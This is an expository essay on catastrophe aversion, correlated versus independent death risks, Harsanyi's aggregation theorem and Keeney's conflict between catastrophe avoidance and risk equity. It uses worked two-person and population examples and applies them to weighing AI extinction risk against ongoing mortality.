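# Catastrophe avoidance and ex ante versus ex post equity in judging AI risk

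## Do deaths count for more when they come together?

Floods, epidemics, reactor accidents and new technologies can kill many people at once, and governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing each. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) write in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the most common measure of such a danger is probably the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of every possible death toll multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and the certain loss of ten people both come to ten expected deaths. Economists, decision analysts and philosophers disagree about whether these two dangers are equally bad and, if not, which is worse.

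The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because the outcome people fear most, human extinction, would kill everyone together, while the hoped-for benefits include fewer of the deaths that now occur one by one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) sets a risk of immediate universal death against the 170,000 people who die every day. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

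### Two people, three patterns

Suppose Ann and Bob each face a 50% chance of death, and two fair coins decide who dies. In the fixed pattern, Ann dies if the first coin lands heads and Bob dies if it lands tails, so exactly one of them dies. In the independent pattern, the first coin decides whether Ann dies and the second decides whether Bob does. In the shared pattern, both die if the first coin lands heads and both live if it lands tails.

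| Pattern | Person | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ann | dies | dies | lives | lives |
| | Bob | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| Independent | Ann | dies | dies | lives | lives |
| | Bob | dies | lives | dies | lives |
| Shared | Ann | dies | dies | lives | lives |
| | Bob | dies | dies | lives | lives |

Each column of fates is a state of the world, one complete way the uncertainty could turn out, and each state has a probability of 25%. The two rows of a pattern, together with those probabilities, make up a prospect, which lists what would happen to each person in each state. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2014) arranges prospects in the same kind of grid in *Evaluating risky prospects*. Each row on its own gives one person's individual risk. Ann's row is the same in every pattern. Bob's deaths move from column to column, but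 he always dies in two of the four states, so his risk stays at 50% and the expected number of deaths stays at one.

| | Fixed | Independent | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no one dies | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that exactly one dies | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Chance that both die | 0 | 25% | 50% |

The three patterns differ only in correlation, which measures how closely the two people's fates go together. It runs from −1, where one person dies exactly when the other lives, to +1, where they live or die together. Bernard and colleagues give a general formula for the chance that both die. When each person's risk is one half, it reduces to (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 0, 25% and 50% for the three patterns. The full range of correlations is possible only when both risks are 50%. If two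 people each face a 1% risk, both must survive at least 98% of the time, so their fates cannot be exact opposites, and the lowest possible correlation is about −0.01.

In the table, the chance that both people die and the chance that both survive rise by the same amount. This holds for any two people whose individual risks stay fixed. If a planner lowers the chance that both die by one percentage point, the chance that both survive also falls by one point, and the chance that exactly one dies rises by two. Rejecting the shared pattern because everyone might die therefore also means giving up its even chance that everyone survives.

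### A thousand people

The contrast is sharper with more people. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1% risk of death, so the expected toll is ten. If the risks are independent, the actual toll will almost certainly be near ten. The chance that between 4 and 16 people die is about 96%, and the chance that more than 30 die is below one in ten million. The chance that nobody dies is roughly one in 23,000, and the chance that all 1,000 die is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

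If a single event instead has a 1% chance of killing all 1,000 people, each person's risk and the expected toll of ten stay the same, but the chance that no one dies rises to 99% and the chance that everyone dies rises to 1%. A lottery that picks exactly ten victims would correspond to the fixed pattern, with no chance that everyone survives or that everyone dies.

Real dangers mostly lie somewhere between these arrangements, and often nobody knows where. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of an earthquake. Whether buildings fall together depends on the epicentre, the soil and how the buildings are aligned, all of which may be hard to estimate. If three buildings each have a one-in-three chance of collapse, the expected toll is one, but that could mean that exactly one is certain to fall or that there is a one-in-three chance that all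 three will. A planner could fix the toll at one by protecting two buildings completely and leaving the third to fall, but this would abandon whoever is inside it. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when the correlation is unknown, spreading protection more evenly always makes the total more uncertain.

Bernard and colleagues point out that with more than two people, knowing the correlation between every pair is no longer enough to work out how likely each death toll is. "Correlation" for a large population is therefore shorthand for the whole pattern of who dies with whom.

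### Reading along the rows or down the columns

Economists compare prospects by imagining a planner, an impartial evaluator who ranks them on behalf of everyone they affect. The planner needs a measure of how well off each person ends up, called utility. In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009) lets utility stand for any notion of advantage that the planner considers relevant, provided that the numbers are comparable between people. For matters of life and death, it is often enough to give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. A person's expected utility is the average of their utility across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 in every pattern.

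Bovens describes two ways to reach a verdict from the grid. In the ex ante approach, the planner works along the rows, valuing each person's prospects and then combining those values. All three patterns give the same pair of numbers, 0.5 and 0.5, so a planner using only these numbers cannot tell the patterns apart. In the ex post approach, the planner works down the columns, valuing each state as a finished outcome and then combining the states. Here the patterns differ, because the fixed pattern has one survivor in every column, while the shared pattern has two survivors in half of the columns and none in the rest. Bovens thinks the name "ex post" is poorly chosen, since the planner still makes the judgement before the coins land. The name means that the planner evaluates possible outcomes rather than each person's chances.

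A planner who takes the ex post route may still conclude that the difference is of no importance. Score the loss of no one as 0, the loss of one person as 1 and the loss of both as *B*, with higher scores for worse outcomes, and let the planner average the scores over the states. If *q* is the chance that both die, the chance that exactly one dies is 1 − 2*q*, and the average is

(1 − 2*q*) + *qB* = 1 + *q*(*B* − 2).

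For a planner of this kind, the dispute depends only on how bad the second death is compared with the first. If losing both is exactly twice as bad as losing one, then *B* is 2, *q* drops out, and all three patterns score 1. If *B* is 3, the fixed, independent and shared patterns score 1, 1.25 and 1.5, so the shared fate is worst. If *B* is 1.5, they score 1, 0.875 and 0.75, so the shared fate is least bad.

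### Worse, no different, or less bad

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call the three possible attitudes catastrophe aversion, catastrophe neutrality and catastrophe acceptance. Each has serious defenders.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is among those who think deaths count for more when they come together. In an example that Rheinberger and Treich quote, he imagines a government facing three dangers, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first carries a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, the second an even chance of 400, and the third the certainty of 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he holds that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney had already formally defined catastrophe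 aversion in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), where he also showed that it conflicts with sharing risk equally.

Official practice follows the view that correlation makes no difference. In standard cost-benefit analysis, economists multiply the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich were writing. At that price, removing the danger to Ann and Bob is worth $8 million whichever pattern they face, even though only one pattern might kill them both. Utilitarianism also supports this view. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, identify minimising the expected loss of lives as the utilitarian objective. A utilitarian adds up everyone's utility, so Bob's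 death reduces the total by the same amount whether or not Ann dies too.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on the value of life in 1968, gave the best-known argument for the opposite of Sunstein's view. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but no one knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that all four live. Each person's risk is 25% either way, so Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to share a plane, which would almost eliminate the risk of bereavement.

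Yet few people would give a president and vice-president the same advice. Rheinberger and Treich compare the two cases. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, flying together means a 1% chance of losing both leaders. Flying separately cuts that to 0.01% but brings a 1.98% chance of losing exactly one. People accept the higher chance of a death because it makes it nearly certain that one leader will survive to govern.

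Neither journey isolates the effect of the pattern of deaths, because in both of them the deaths also affect other people. Grief harms the surviving relatives, and the loss of a government's leaders harms the public. A planner can count such harms by lowering the utilities of those who suffer them, and the question is whether the pattern of deaths still matters after that. Fleurbaey insists that the utilities in each state must already include everything relevant about how things turned out. He suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people because of a similar side effect, the risk that a disaster in one generation poses to the existence of later ones. He argues that this risk gives no further reason for catastrophe avoidance if the planner already counts those later generations. Fleurbaey's remaining concern is inequality. In the fixed pattern one person always ends up far worse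 off than the other, while in the shared pattern Ann and Bob fare alike however the coins land, and the criterion he proposes ranks the shared pattern as the best of the three.

A planner can accept that bookkeeping and still care more about the chance that nobody survives than about the gap between the living and the dead. Bovens finds both concerns reasonable and doubts that either should always take priority. His example is contaminated food, which may cause isolated casualties or a rare mass outbreak. The grid of ones and zeros is the same whether the worst outcome is death or a ruinous medical bill, but he suggests that the planner's priority may differ. If the worst outcome is death, the planner may care most about avoiding a state in which everyone dies. If it is the bill, the planner may care more about avoiding a state in which some people are destitute while their neighbours are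 untouched, and would then prefer that the misfortune fell on everyone or on no one.

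## Why adding up individual expected utilities ignores how deaths are correlated

In the two-person example, correlation stopped mattering when the planner scored the loss of both people as exactly twice as bad as the loss of one. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for scoring deaths this way in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that a planner who accepts three premises must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

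### The theorem and its proof

The premises draw on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, which requires a ranking of prospects to meet four conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects, and it must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both must not change which is better. Finally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C must be better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. If a ranking meets all four conditions, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

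Harsanyi's premises are:

1. The ranking of prospects for each person, taken alone, obeys expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking of prospects for society obeys it too.
3. The two rankings are linked by ex ante Pareto: a prospect that gives everyone higher expected utility is better, and two prospects between which everyone is indifferent are equally good.

It follows that the planner's value for a prospect must take the form

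*w*₁E(*u*₁) + *w*₂E(*u*₂) + … + *w*ₙE(*u*ₙ),

where E(*u*ᵢ) is person *i*'s expected utility and *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the 1955 version used only the second half of ex ante Pareto, the part about indifference. That half leaves the signs of the weights open. As Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, points out, even a planner who wanted total utility to be as low as possible would satisfy it. The first half rules that planner out, and if the planner is also impartial between people, the weights are positive and equal.

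Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people who are dividing fruit, and their steps carry over to any good. Set Ann's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, and do the same for Bob. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the planner's value for the outcome in which Ann has utility *a* and Bob has utility *b*, with *V*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann *a*, Bob *b* | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
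| Second toss | Ann *a*, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob *b* |

Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of *b* or 0. Both are indifferent, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. The planner's ranking obeys expected utility theory, so the average value of the two outcomes must be the same in each row, which gives

*V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).

The last step uses the definition of Ann's utility scale. An outcome has utility *a* for her when it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If Bob's utility is 0 either way, both are indifferent between the outcome and the gamble, so *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *V*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the planner's value is *a* × *V*(1, 0) + *b* × *V*(0, 1), a weighted sum. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome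 for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it until 1992.

The dispute about catastrophes is over how to compare the two coin tosses in the table. In the first toss Ann and Bob do well or badly together, and in the second exactly one of them does well. The proof assumes that these patterns are equally good and derives the adding up of utilities from that assumption. Someone who already believes that shared disasters are worse will therefore reject the assumption, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it beyond whatever independent appeal ex ante Pareto has for them.

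Hänni gives a shorter proof using linear algebra, and applying it to life and death shows exactly what the theorem excludes. There are four possible outcomes: both live, only Ann lives, only Bob lives, or neither lives. In that order, Ann's utilities are (1, 1, 0, 0) and Bob's are (1, 0, 1, 0). A planner could shift a little probability in the proportions (+1, −1, −1, +1), making it more likely that the two live or die together. Ann's chance of survival stays the same because she gains in the first outcome what she loses in the second, and Bob's stays the same because his loss is in the third. With four outcomes and two people, every shift that leaves both individual risks unchanged is a multiple of this one. If the shift changed the planner's average score, the planner would be ranking prospects between which everyone is indifferent, which the indifference half of ex ante Pareto forbids.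 The average changes in proportion to *B* − 2, where *B* is again the score for losing both people, so *B* must equal 2.

### Arithmetic and unanimity

Correlation neutrality, the property of ranking prospects by individual risks alone, follows from the theorem because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the quantities being added depend on one another. To judge a danger to 1,000 people, a planner who adds utilities needs only each person's probability of dying. This holds even if the planner weights people unequally, since each weight multiplies a number that depends only on one person's risk.

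A second derivation does not require adding up utilities. If two prospects give each person the same individual risk, and what is good for each person depends only on that person's own risk, then everyone is indifferent between the prospects, and Pareto indifference makes them equally good. This argument does not assume expected utility for society or even for individuals. It applies both to a planner who cares only about the person with the worst chances and to one who cares about the total. Rheinberger and Treich accordingly find that every ex ante approach is neutral towards catastrophe.

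The second derivation also shows that a planner who departs from neutrality can override a preference that everyone affected shares. A planner who scores the loss of both Ann and Bob at 3 prefers the fixed pattern, at 1, to the shared one, at 1.5, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent. If the chance that both die is cut from 50% to 40%, the shared pattern's score falls to 1.2, which is still worse than 1. The planner therefore still chooses the fixed pattern, where each person's risk is 50%, although both would rather face 40%. This disagreement lasts until the shared risk falls to one in three.

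The opposite attitude can also lead a planner to choose a higher risk for everyone. A planner who scores the loss of both Ann and Bob at 1.5 prefers the shared pattern, which scores 0.75, to the fixed pattern, which scores 1. Suppose the fixed pattern is improved so that there is a 20% chance that nobody dies and an 80% chance that exactly one person does, with Ann and Bob equally likely to be the victim. Each person's risk is now 40%, but the improved pattern scores 0.8, so the planner still chooses the shared pattern, where each person's risk is 50%.

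In larger groups the sacrifice can be enormous. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by the square of the death toll, so that 1,000 deaths are a million times as bad as one. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1% risk of death, the expected score is about 110. A one-in-5,000 chance of a single event that kills them all has an expected score of 200. The planner would therefore choose the independent risks, even though they make each person fifty times as likely to die. Squaring gives large death tolls a lot of extra weight and is only an illustration. Under a rule that gave them less, the planner would override everyone in fewer cases, but still in some.

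The construction works for any strict preference between patterns, provided that the planner's ranking does not jump when probabilities change slightly. The preference will then survive some small reduction in everyone's risk under the other pattern. The planner can avoid overriding a unanimous preference only by ranking prospects by the sum and using the pattern to break exact ties. But real policies hardly ever tie, so the concern about catastrophes would almost never affect a decision. Some writers, including Fleurbaey, accept the conflict with unanimity because they think people's agreement about chances should count for less than their interests once the outcome is known.

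### Aversion to inequality does not help

Two of the most common ways to make a planner averse to inequality preserve correlation neutrality, so the planner is still indifferent to whether people share a fate. Both use an increasing function φ that flattens as it rises, such as the square root, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If φ is the square root, two people with five units of well-being each have a total of 4.47, while one person with ten units and another with none have a total of 3.16.

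*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) gives the formulas. The ex ante version applies φ to each person's expected utility and adds the results, Σφ(E(*u*ᵢ)). The ex post version applies φ to each person's utility in each state, adds across people, and then takes the expected value, E(Σφ(*u*ᵢ)). The table shows the values for Ann and Bob when φ is the square root, survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. It adds a prospect that Rheinberger and Treich also consider, in which Ann is sure to live and Bob is sure to die. The last row applies φ to the two people's total utility in each state.

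| Criterion | Fixed | Independent | Shared | Bob sure to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of φ(expected utility) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Expected sum of φ(utility) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected φ(total utility) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1 |

In the second row, each person has an expected utility of 0.5 under the first three patterns, so each pattern scores twice the square root of 0.5, or 1.41. This criterion scores Bob's certain death lower because his chances are worse than Ann's, but it gives the same score to all three patterns with equal chances. In the third row, the fixed pattern gives a total of 1 in every state, while the shared pattern gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 1.

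The third row may seem odd, since this criterion is applied to final outcomes and favors equal ones, yet it ranks the pattern in which Ann and Bob always end up equal no higher than the fixed one. This happens because φ measures how badly off each person is in absolute terms, without comparing them with anyone else. One person dies in every state of the fixed pattern and two die in half the states of the shared one, so the average number of deaths is the same. Fleurbaey examines what changes between such patterns. Moving from fixed to shared leaves Ann's row unchanged and only reorders Bob's, so a criterion that evaluates people one by one rates Bob's row the same as before. Adler and colleagues prove the general result that cost-benefit analysis, utilitarianism and both versions with φ all fail to be catastrophe averse, because they add up a separate contribution from each person.

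The two criteria violate different premises of Harsanyi's. The ex ante version breaks his second premise, because it values the coin toss that decides who dies at 1.41 and each of the two possible results at 1. No ranking that obeys expected utility theory can value a gamble above all its possible results. The ex post version breaks ex ante Pareto. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 1.5 units of well-being for certain, or take a gamble in which a single coin toss gives both of them 4 units or both of them nothing. Each has an expected utility of 2 from the gamble, so both prefer it, but the criterion scores the gamble at 2 and the certain prospect at about 2.45. A planner who uses this criterion already overrides unanimous preferences and is still indifferent to correlation. A planner concerned with catastrophe must therefore not only give up ex ante Pareto but also stop adding up values across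 people.

The last row of the table shows one way to do that. It applies the curve to the total, so the value of Bob's survival in a given state depends on whether Ann is alive in it, and the shared pattern ranks worst. Adler and colleagues find that criteria of this form are catastrophe averse when the outer function flattens as it rises. If the function steepens, the shared pattern ranks best.

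### Risk aversion about money is something else

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, which implies that people are averse to risking their income. It does not necessarily follow that a society of risk-averse people should be averse to collective losses. Rheinberger and Treich observe that economic models of climate catastrophe encourage this inference by representing society as a single imaginary person, the representative agent, who dislikes risks to aggregate consumption. The modelers presume that society should be averse to catastrophe in the same way.

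In a simple example, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of consuming $100,000 or $25,000 a year, and utility is the square root of consumption in thousands of dollars, so the good result gives 10 and the bad one 5. Both are risk averse, since each would prefer any certain amount above $56,250 to the gamble, which averages $62,500. Yet the sum of their expected utilities is 15 whether one coin toss gives them both the same result or exactly one of them is certain to get $25,000. Their risk aversion doesn't make the sum depend on how their results are correlated, because the square root is applied to each person's consumption before the planner adds the utilities.

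Now suppose a representative agent replaces them and receives the average of their consumption. If one coin decides for both, the agent has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 5, so its expected utility is 7.5. If exactly one of them is poor, the average is always $62,500 and the agent's utility is 7.9. The difference arises because averaging implicitly assumes that the lucky person shares with the unlucky one, not because the agent dislikes shared losses for their own sake. If Ann and Bob actually pool their income, each has $62,500 for certain. This changes their individual risks and raises each person's expected utility, so the ordinary sum rises too.

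Even a planner who is neutral about correlation can judge correlated economic losses to be worse than independent ones, because when a disaster strikes everyone, nobody can pay the insurance claims. Deaths can't be pooled in this way, since a survivor can support a dead person's family but can't give the dead person part of their own life. Rheinberger and Treich note that the standard climate-economy models, such as DICE, RICE, FUND and PAGE, use a utilitarian objective and give no weight to whether deaths occur together.

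### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis adds amounts of money rather than utilities, but it also ignores how deaths are correlated, because each amount depends on one person's situation. Someone who would pay $800 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death has a value of a statistical life of $8 million. If 10,000 people would each pay that much, together they would pay $8 million for a measure that saves one life on average.

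In the model that Adler and colleagues use, a person with wealth *c* survives with probability *p*. Wealth has utility *u*(*c*) if the person lives and *v*(*c*) if they die and leave it to others. The value of a statistical life is then

[*u*(*c*) − *v*(*c*)] / [*p* *u*′(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *v*′(*c*)].

The numerator is the utility that survival adds. The denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar, where *u*′ and *v*′ are the utility it adds in life and after death. Neither term includes what happens to other people. To judge a policy that makes small changes, the analyst multiplies each person's change in survival probability by this ratio, adds the change in the person's wealth, and sums over everyone.

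The resulting total still differs from a utilitarian one. If utility is the square root of wealth and bequests have no value, the formula reduces to 2*c*/*p*. Someone with $1 million then has a value of about $2 million at a 99% chance of survival and $4 million at 50%, because money is worth less to a person who may not live to spend it. The value also rises with wealth. Government agencies mostly avoid these differences by using one figure for everyone, which brings the calculation closer to counting expected deaths. Correlation between deaths doesn't affect the result in either case.

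The choice affects how much a society spends on protection. Rheinberger and Treich model a planner who can pay to reduce the damage done by a hazard. The utilitarian planner spends until another dollar reduces the expected damage by one dollar. That condition depends only on the expected number of victims, so the best level of spending is the same for scattered accidents as for a single disaster. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more, and a catastrophe-accepting one spends less. Both also need far more information. Fleurbaey compares formulas for the value of making a hazard less likely and finds that the additive criteria require only each person's own distribution of lifespans, while a criterion that responds to correlation requires the joint distribution. For 1,000 people who may each live or die, the planner would need a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes instead of 1,000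 individual probabilities.

### What if people care about each other, or about humanity?

The argument from unanimity relied on the assumption that each person's good depends only on that person's own fate. Harsanyi's theorem does not require this assumption, so Ann's utility can depend on whether Bob lives. Correlation between their deaths can then affect the sum by changing her expected utility.

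Suppose Ann and Bob each get 1 from their own survival and a further *k* if at least one of them survives, because each wants something of their small society to continue. A survivor loses *g* through grief if the other dies. Each person's expected utility is 0.5 + *k* − 0.5*g* in the fixed pattern, where exactly one of them dies, and 0.5 + 0.5*k* in the shared one, where they live or die together. If *k* is larger than *g*, both prefer the fixed pattern. If *g* is larger, both prefer to share a fate, as Schelling expected of the family choosing aircraft. A planner who adds up expected utilities has the same preference as they do in both cases. Ex ante Pareto previously conflicted with a concern for correlation, but it now requires one because Ann and Bob themselves care how their deaths are correlated.

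Counting people's preference for humanity's survival in their own utilities has a limited effect, even for those who accept the approach. Suppose the example is extended to a population of any size, without grief, and everyone gets the bonus *k* as long as anyone survives. Each death that leaves survivors reduces total utility by 1, while extinction reduces it by 1 + *k* per person. Extinction is therefore 1 + *k* times as bad as the same number of deaths without the loss of the bonus. For it to be twice as bad, people would have to value humanity's survival, on average, as much as their own lives. If *k* is 0.1, people facing a 1% chance of dying together would accept independent risks of up to 1.1% instead, as long as the population is large enough that someone is almost certain to survive. This aversion to catastrophe is much milder than Sunstein's, and it depends on people's preferences.

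The more serious objection is that including such preferences may count the same good twice. Suppose a planner can rescue either Bob or Carol, who each value their own survival at 1. Ten other people each value Bob's survival at 0.1, out of pure goodwill, and nobody else has heard of Carol. Adding up the preferences makes Bob's life worth 2 and Carol's worth 1. But the ten people value Bob's survival because of its value to Bob, which the planner has already counted. Counting their goodwill as well makes well-known people worth more than obscure ones. The same objection applies to concern for humanity. If Ann wants humanity to survive for the sake of the people who would live, and the planner already counts those people, adding her bonus counts them again.

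For this reason, several writers restrict which utilities may enter the sum. Fleurbaey lets them refer only to personal situations, and applies the Pareto principle only to personal interests. Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept Pareto indifference only when people's preferences rest on their own welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves interprets each individual ranking as what is better for that person rather than what the person prefers. On this reading, the planner has to ask whether Ann's life goes better if humanity outlasts her. Ann's strong wish that it will could settle the question only if well-being consists in getting what one wants.

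Under this restriction, a planner can still count survivors' grief and the harm of living on in a ruined society, since both are personal losses. There may also be a personal loss when a scientist's or a parent's life work comes to nothing, though philosophers disagree about whether events after a person's death can affect how well that person's life went. The restriction excludes Ann's impartial judgement that extinction would be especially bad. That judgement is an opinion on the question the planner is trying to answer, and adding it to the sum would make the answer depend on how many people already hold it. If the judgement is correct, the reasons for it are not anyone's personal interests, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe ex ante Pareto as the principle that excludes such reasons. Harsanyi meant the principle to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal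 cultural values".

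## Keeney's conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally

The simplest alternative to adding up people's utilities is to judge each outcome by how many people die, without requiring that ten deaths be ten times as bad as one. In 1980, Ralph Keeney found that if people's deaths are independent, a planner who judges outcomes this way cannot both avoid catastrophes and prefer equal risks.

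### Two reasonable aims

Keeney defined catastrophe avoidance by comparing accidents that kill either a given number of people or nobody. A 10% chance of one death and a 1% chance of ten deaths both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths, and a planner who avoids catastrophes prefers the first. The planner must prefer the accident with the smaller possible toll in every pair with equal expected deaths.

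Risk equity concerns who is exposed. Keeney (1980), in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, had in mind projects such as power plants, which often endanger a small group of people while a different group gets the benefits. A planner who minds this will prefer more equal death probabilities when their total is the same. Bernard and colleagues define this preference in terms of transfers that move some risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one, without making the second person the more exposed of the two. Cox objected in 2012 that people cannot hand over a risk of death as they hand over money, but the definition only requires that the planner can choose between policies that expose people differently. For example, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, compare a levee that makes one neighbourhood safe from floods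 and leaves the rest of the city unprotected with a longer system of levees that reduces the risk everywhere without removing it.

### How bad is the next death?

Let *u*(*d*) be the planner's utility for an outcome with *d* deaths, where *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(*d*) falls as *d* rises. An accident that kills *d* people with probability *c*/*d* has *c* expected deaths and an expected utility of *c* × *u*(*d*)/*d*. For a fixed *c*, the planner therefore prefers a smaller, more probable accident to a larger, less probable one if *u*(*d*)/*d* falls as *d* rises, which means that the average harm per death grows with the number of deaths.

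This holds if each further death does more harm than the one before. A planner with such a utility function is risk averse about the death toll, and so prefers ten certain deaths to an even chance of none or twenty. For two people the converse also holds, since *u*(2)/2 is below *u*(1) only if the second death does more harm than the first. In larger groups, the average harm per death can keep rising even if one particular death does slightly less harm than the previous one, so a planner can satisfy Keeney's comparisons without being risk averse at every toll. Bernard and colleagues rule out such exceptions by defining catastrophe aversion directly as risk aversion about the toll.

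By contrast, Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a planner who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must be risk prone. Such a planner counts each further death as less bad than the one before, and so prefers an even chance of no deaths or twenty to ten deaths for certain.

### The proof for two people

Suppose Ann dies with probability *p*₁ and Bob with probability *p*₂, independently of each other. Both die with probability *p*₁*p*₂. If the expected toll is *s* = *p*₁ + *p*₂, the chance that exactly one dies is *s* − 2*p*₁*p*₂, and the chance that neither dies is 1 − *s* + *p*₁*p*₂. The planner's expected utility is then

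(1 − *s*)*u*(0) + *s* *u*(1) + *p*₁*p*₂[*u*(0) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(2)].

If *s* is fixed, only the last term can change. The expression in square brackets is the harm done by the first death minus the harm done by the second. It is negative for a planner who avoids catastrophes, so this planner wants to minimise the product *p*₁*p*₂. But moving an amount of risk *δ* from Ann to Bob raises the product by *δ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *δ*), which is positive for every transfer that brings their risks closer together without reversing them. Each such step towards equality therefore lowers this planner's expected utility, while it raises the expected utility of a risk-prone planner, for whom the expression in brackets is positive.

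The table compares a 20% risk that falls entirely on Ann with the same total split between the two.

| | Ann 20%, Bob 0 | Ann 10%, Bob 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dies | 80% | 81% |
| Exactly one dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0 | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If losing both is *B* times as bad as losing one, the unequal risks score 0.2 and the equal risks score 0.18 + 0.01*B*, where a higher score is again worse. When *B* = 3, the equal risks score 0.21, so the planner prefers that Ann bear all the risk.

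Equal risks spread out the toll because they leave the planner less able to predict who will die. When the risks are as unequal as possible, one person is certain to die and the other is certain to live, so the toll is certain too. Bernard and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of people whose risks are independent. The other people's deaths add a random background toll, and a planner who is risk averse about the total remains risk averse about Ann's and Bob's part of it. However, a more spread-out toll does not imply more equal risks. Blanchet and colleagues compare three people with independent risks of 60%, 20% and 20% to three with risks of 50%, 50% and 0. The first group has the more spread-out toll, although neither group's risks count as more equal than the other's.

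In a large population the effect is small. Suppose 1,000 people face independent risks, with ten deaths expected in total. If 100 of them each face a 10% risk and the rest are safe, the standard deviation of the death toll, a measure of its spread, is 3 deaths. If all 1,000 face a 1% risk, it is 3.15. A single event with a 1% chance of killing everyone has the same expected toll but a standard deviation of 99.5. Keeney's conflict exists in all these cases, but when risks are independent, a planner can distribute them much more equally while making the toll only slightly less predictable. Keeney's theorem assumes independent risks, whereas nearly all the spread in the disasters that worry people comes from correlation.

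### A planner who would rather doom Bob

The conflict is much starker at the 50% risks of the original example. Suppose the planner who took the square root of the total now takes the square root of the fraction of people who survive, so that the outcome is worth 1 if everyone survives, 0.71 if half do and 0 if nobody does. The fixed pattern and Bob's certain death are then both worth 0.71, the independent pattern 0.60 and the shared pattern 0.50.

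The planner is strongly averse to a shared fate. They would assign a value of 0.50 to the certain death of three-quarters of a population, which makes it as bad as an even chance that everyone dies.

The planner considers Bob's certain death just as good as a coin toss that decides which of the two will die, and better than giving each an independent 50% risk. Few people who dislike catastrophes would agree, which suggests that they care about equity as well as the number of deaths.

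### A death toll has no names in it

Keeney's planner considers only the number of deaths, so cannot value equal risks for their own sake. The planner can favor them only for their effect on the probability distribution of the death toll, and if the risks are independent, equalizing them makes that distribution wider. This leads to the odd conclusion that someone who wants danger shared fairly must think the tenth death matters less than the first. People who object to building a power plant beside one small town hardly reason that way. The theorem is better evidence that a concern for fairness should not be represented by a utility function over death tolls than that fair-minded people are unworried by disasters.

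In an example from Gajdos and colleagues, a government can share risk equally without making a catastrophe more likely or more deadly. A country has 100 inhabitants, half in one city and half in another. There is a 20% chance of a hurricane, which would destroy one of the cities, each with equal probability, and kill all 50 people there. The government can spend its whole budget on protecting the first city, which makes the people there safe but leaves those in the second with a 10% risk. Or it can divide the budget so that everyone faces a 5% risk. Under either policy there is a 10% chance that 50 people die and a 90% chance that nobody does. A planner who considers only the number of deaths is therefore indifferent, while Gajdos and colleagues consider it fairer to divide the budget.

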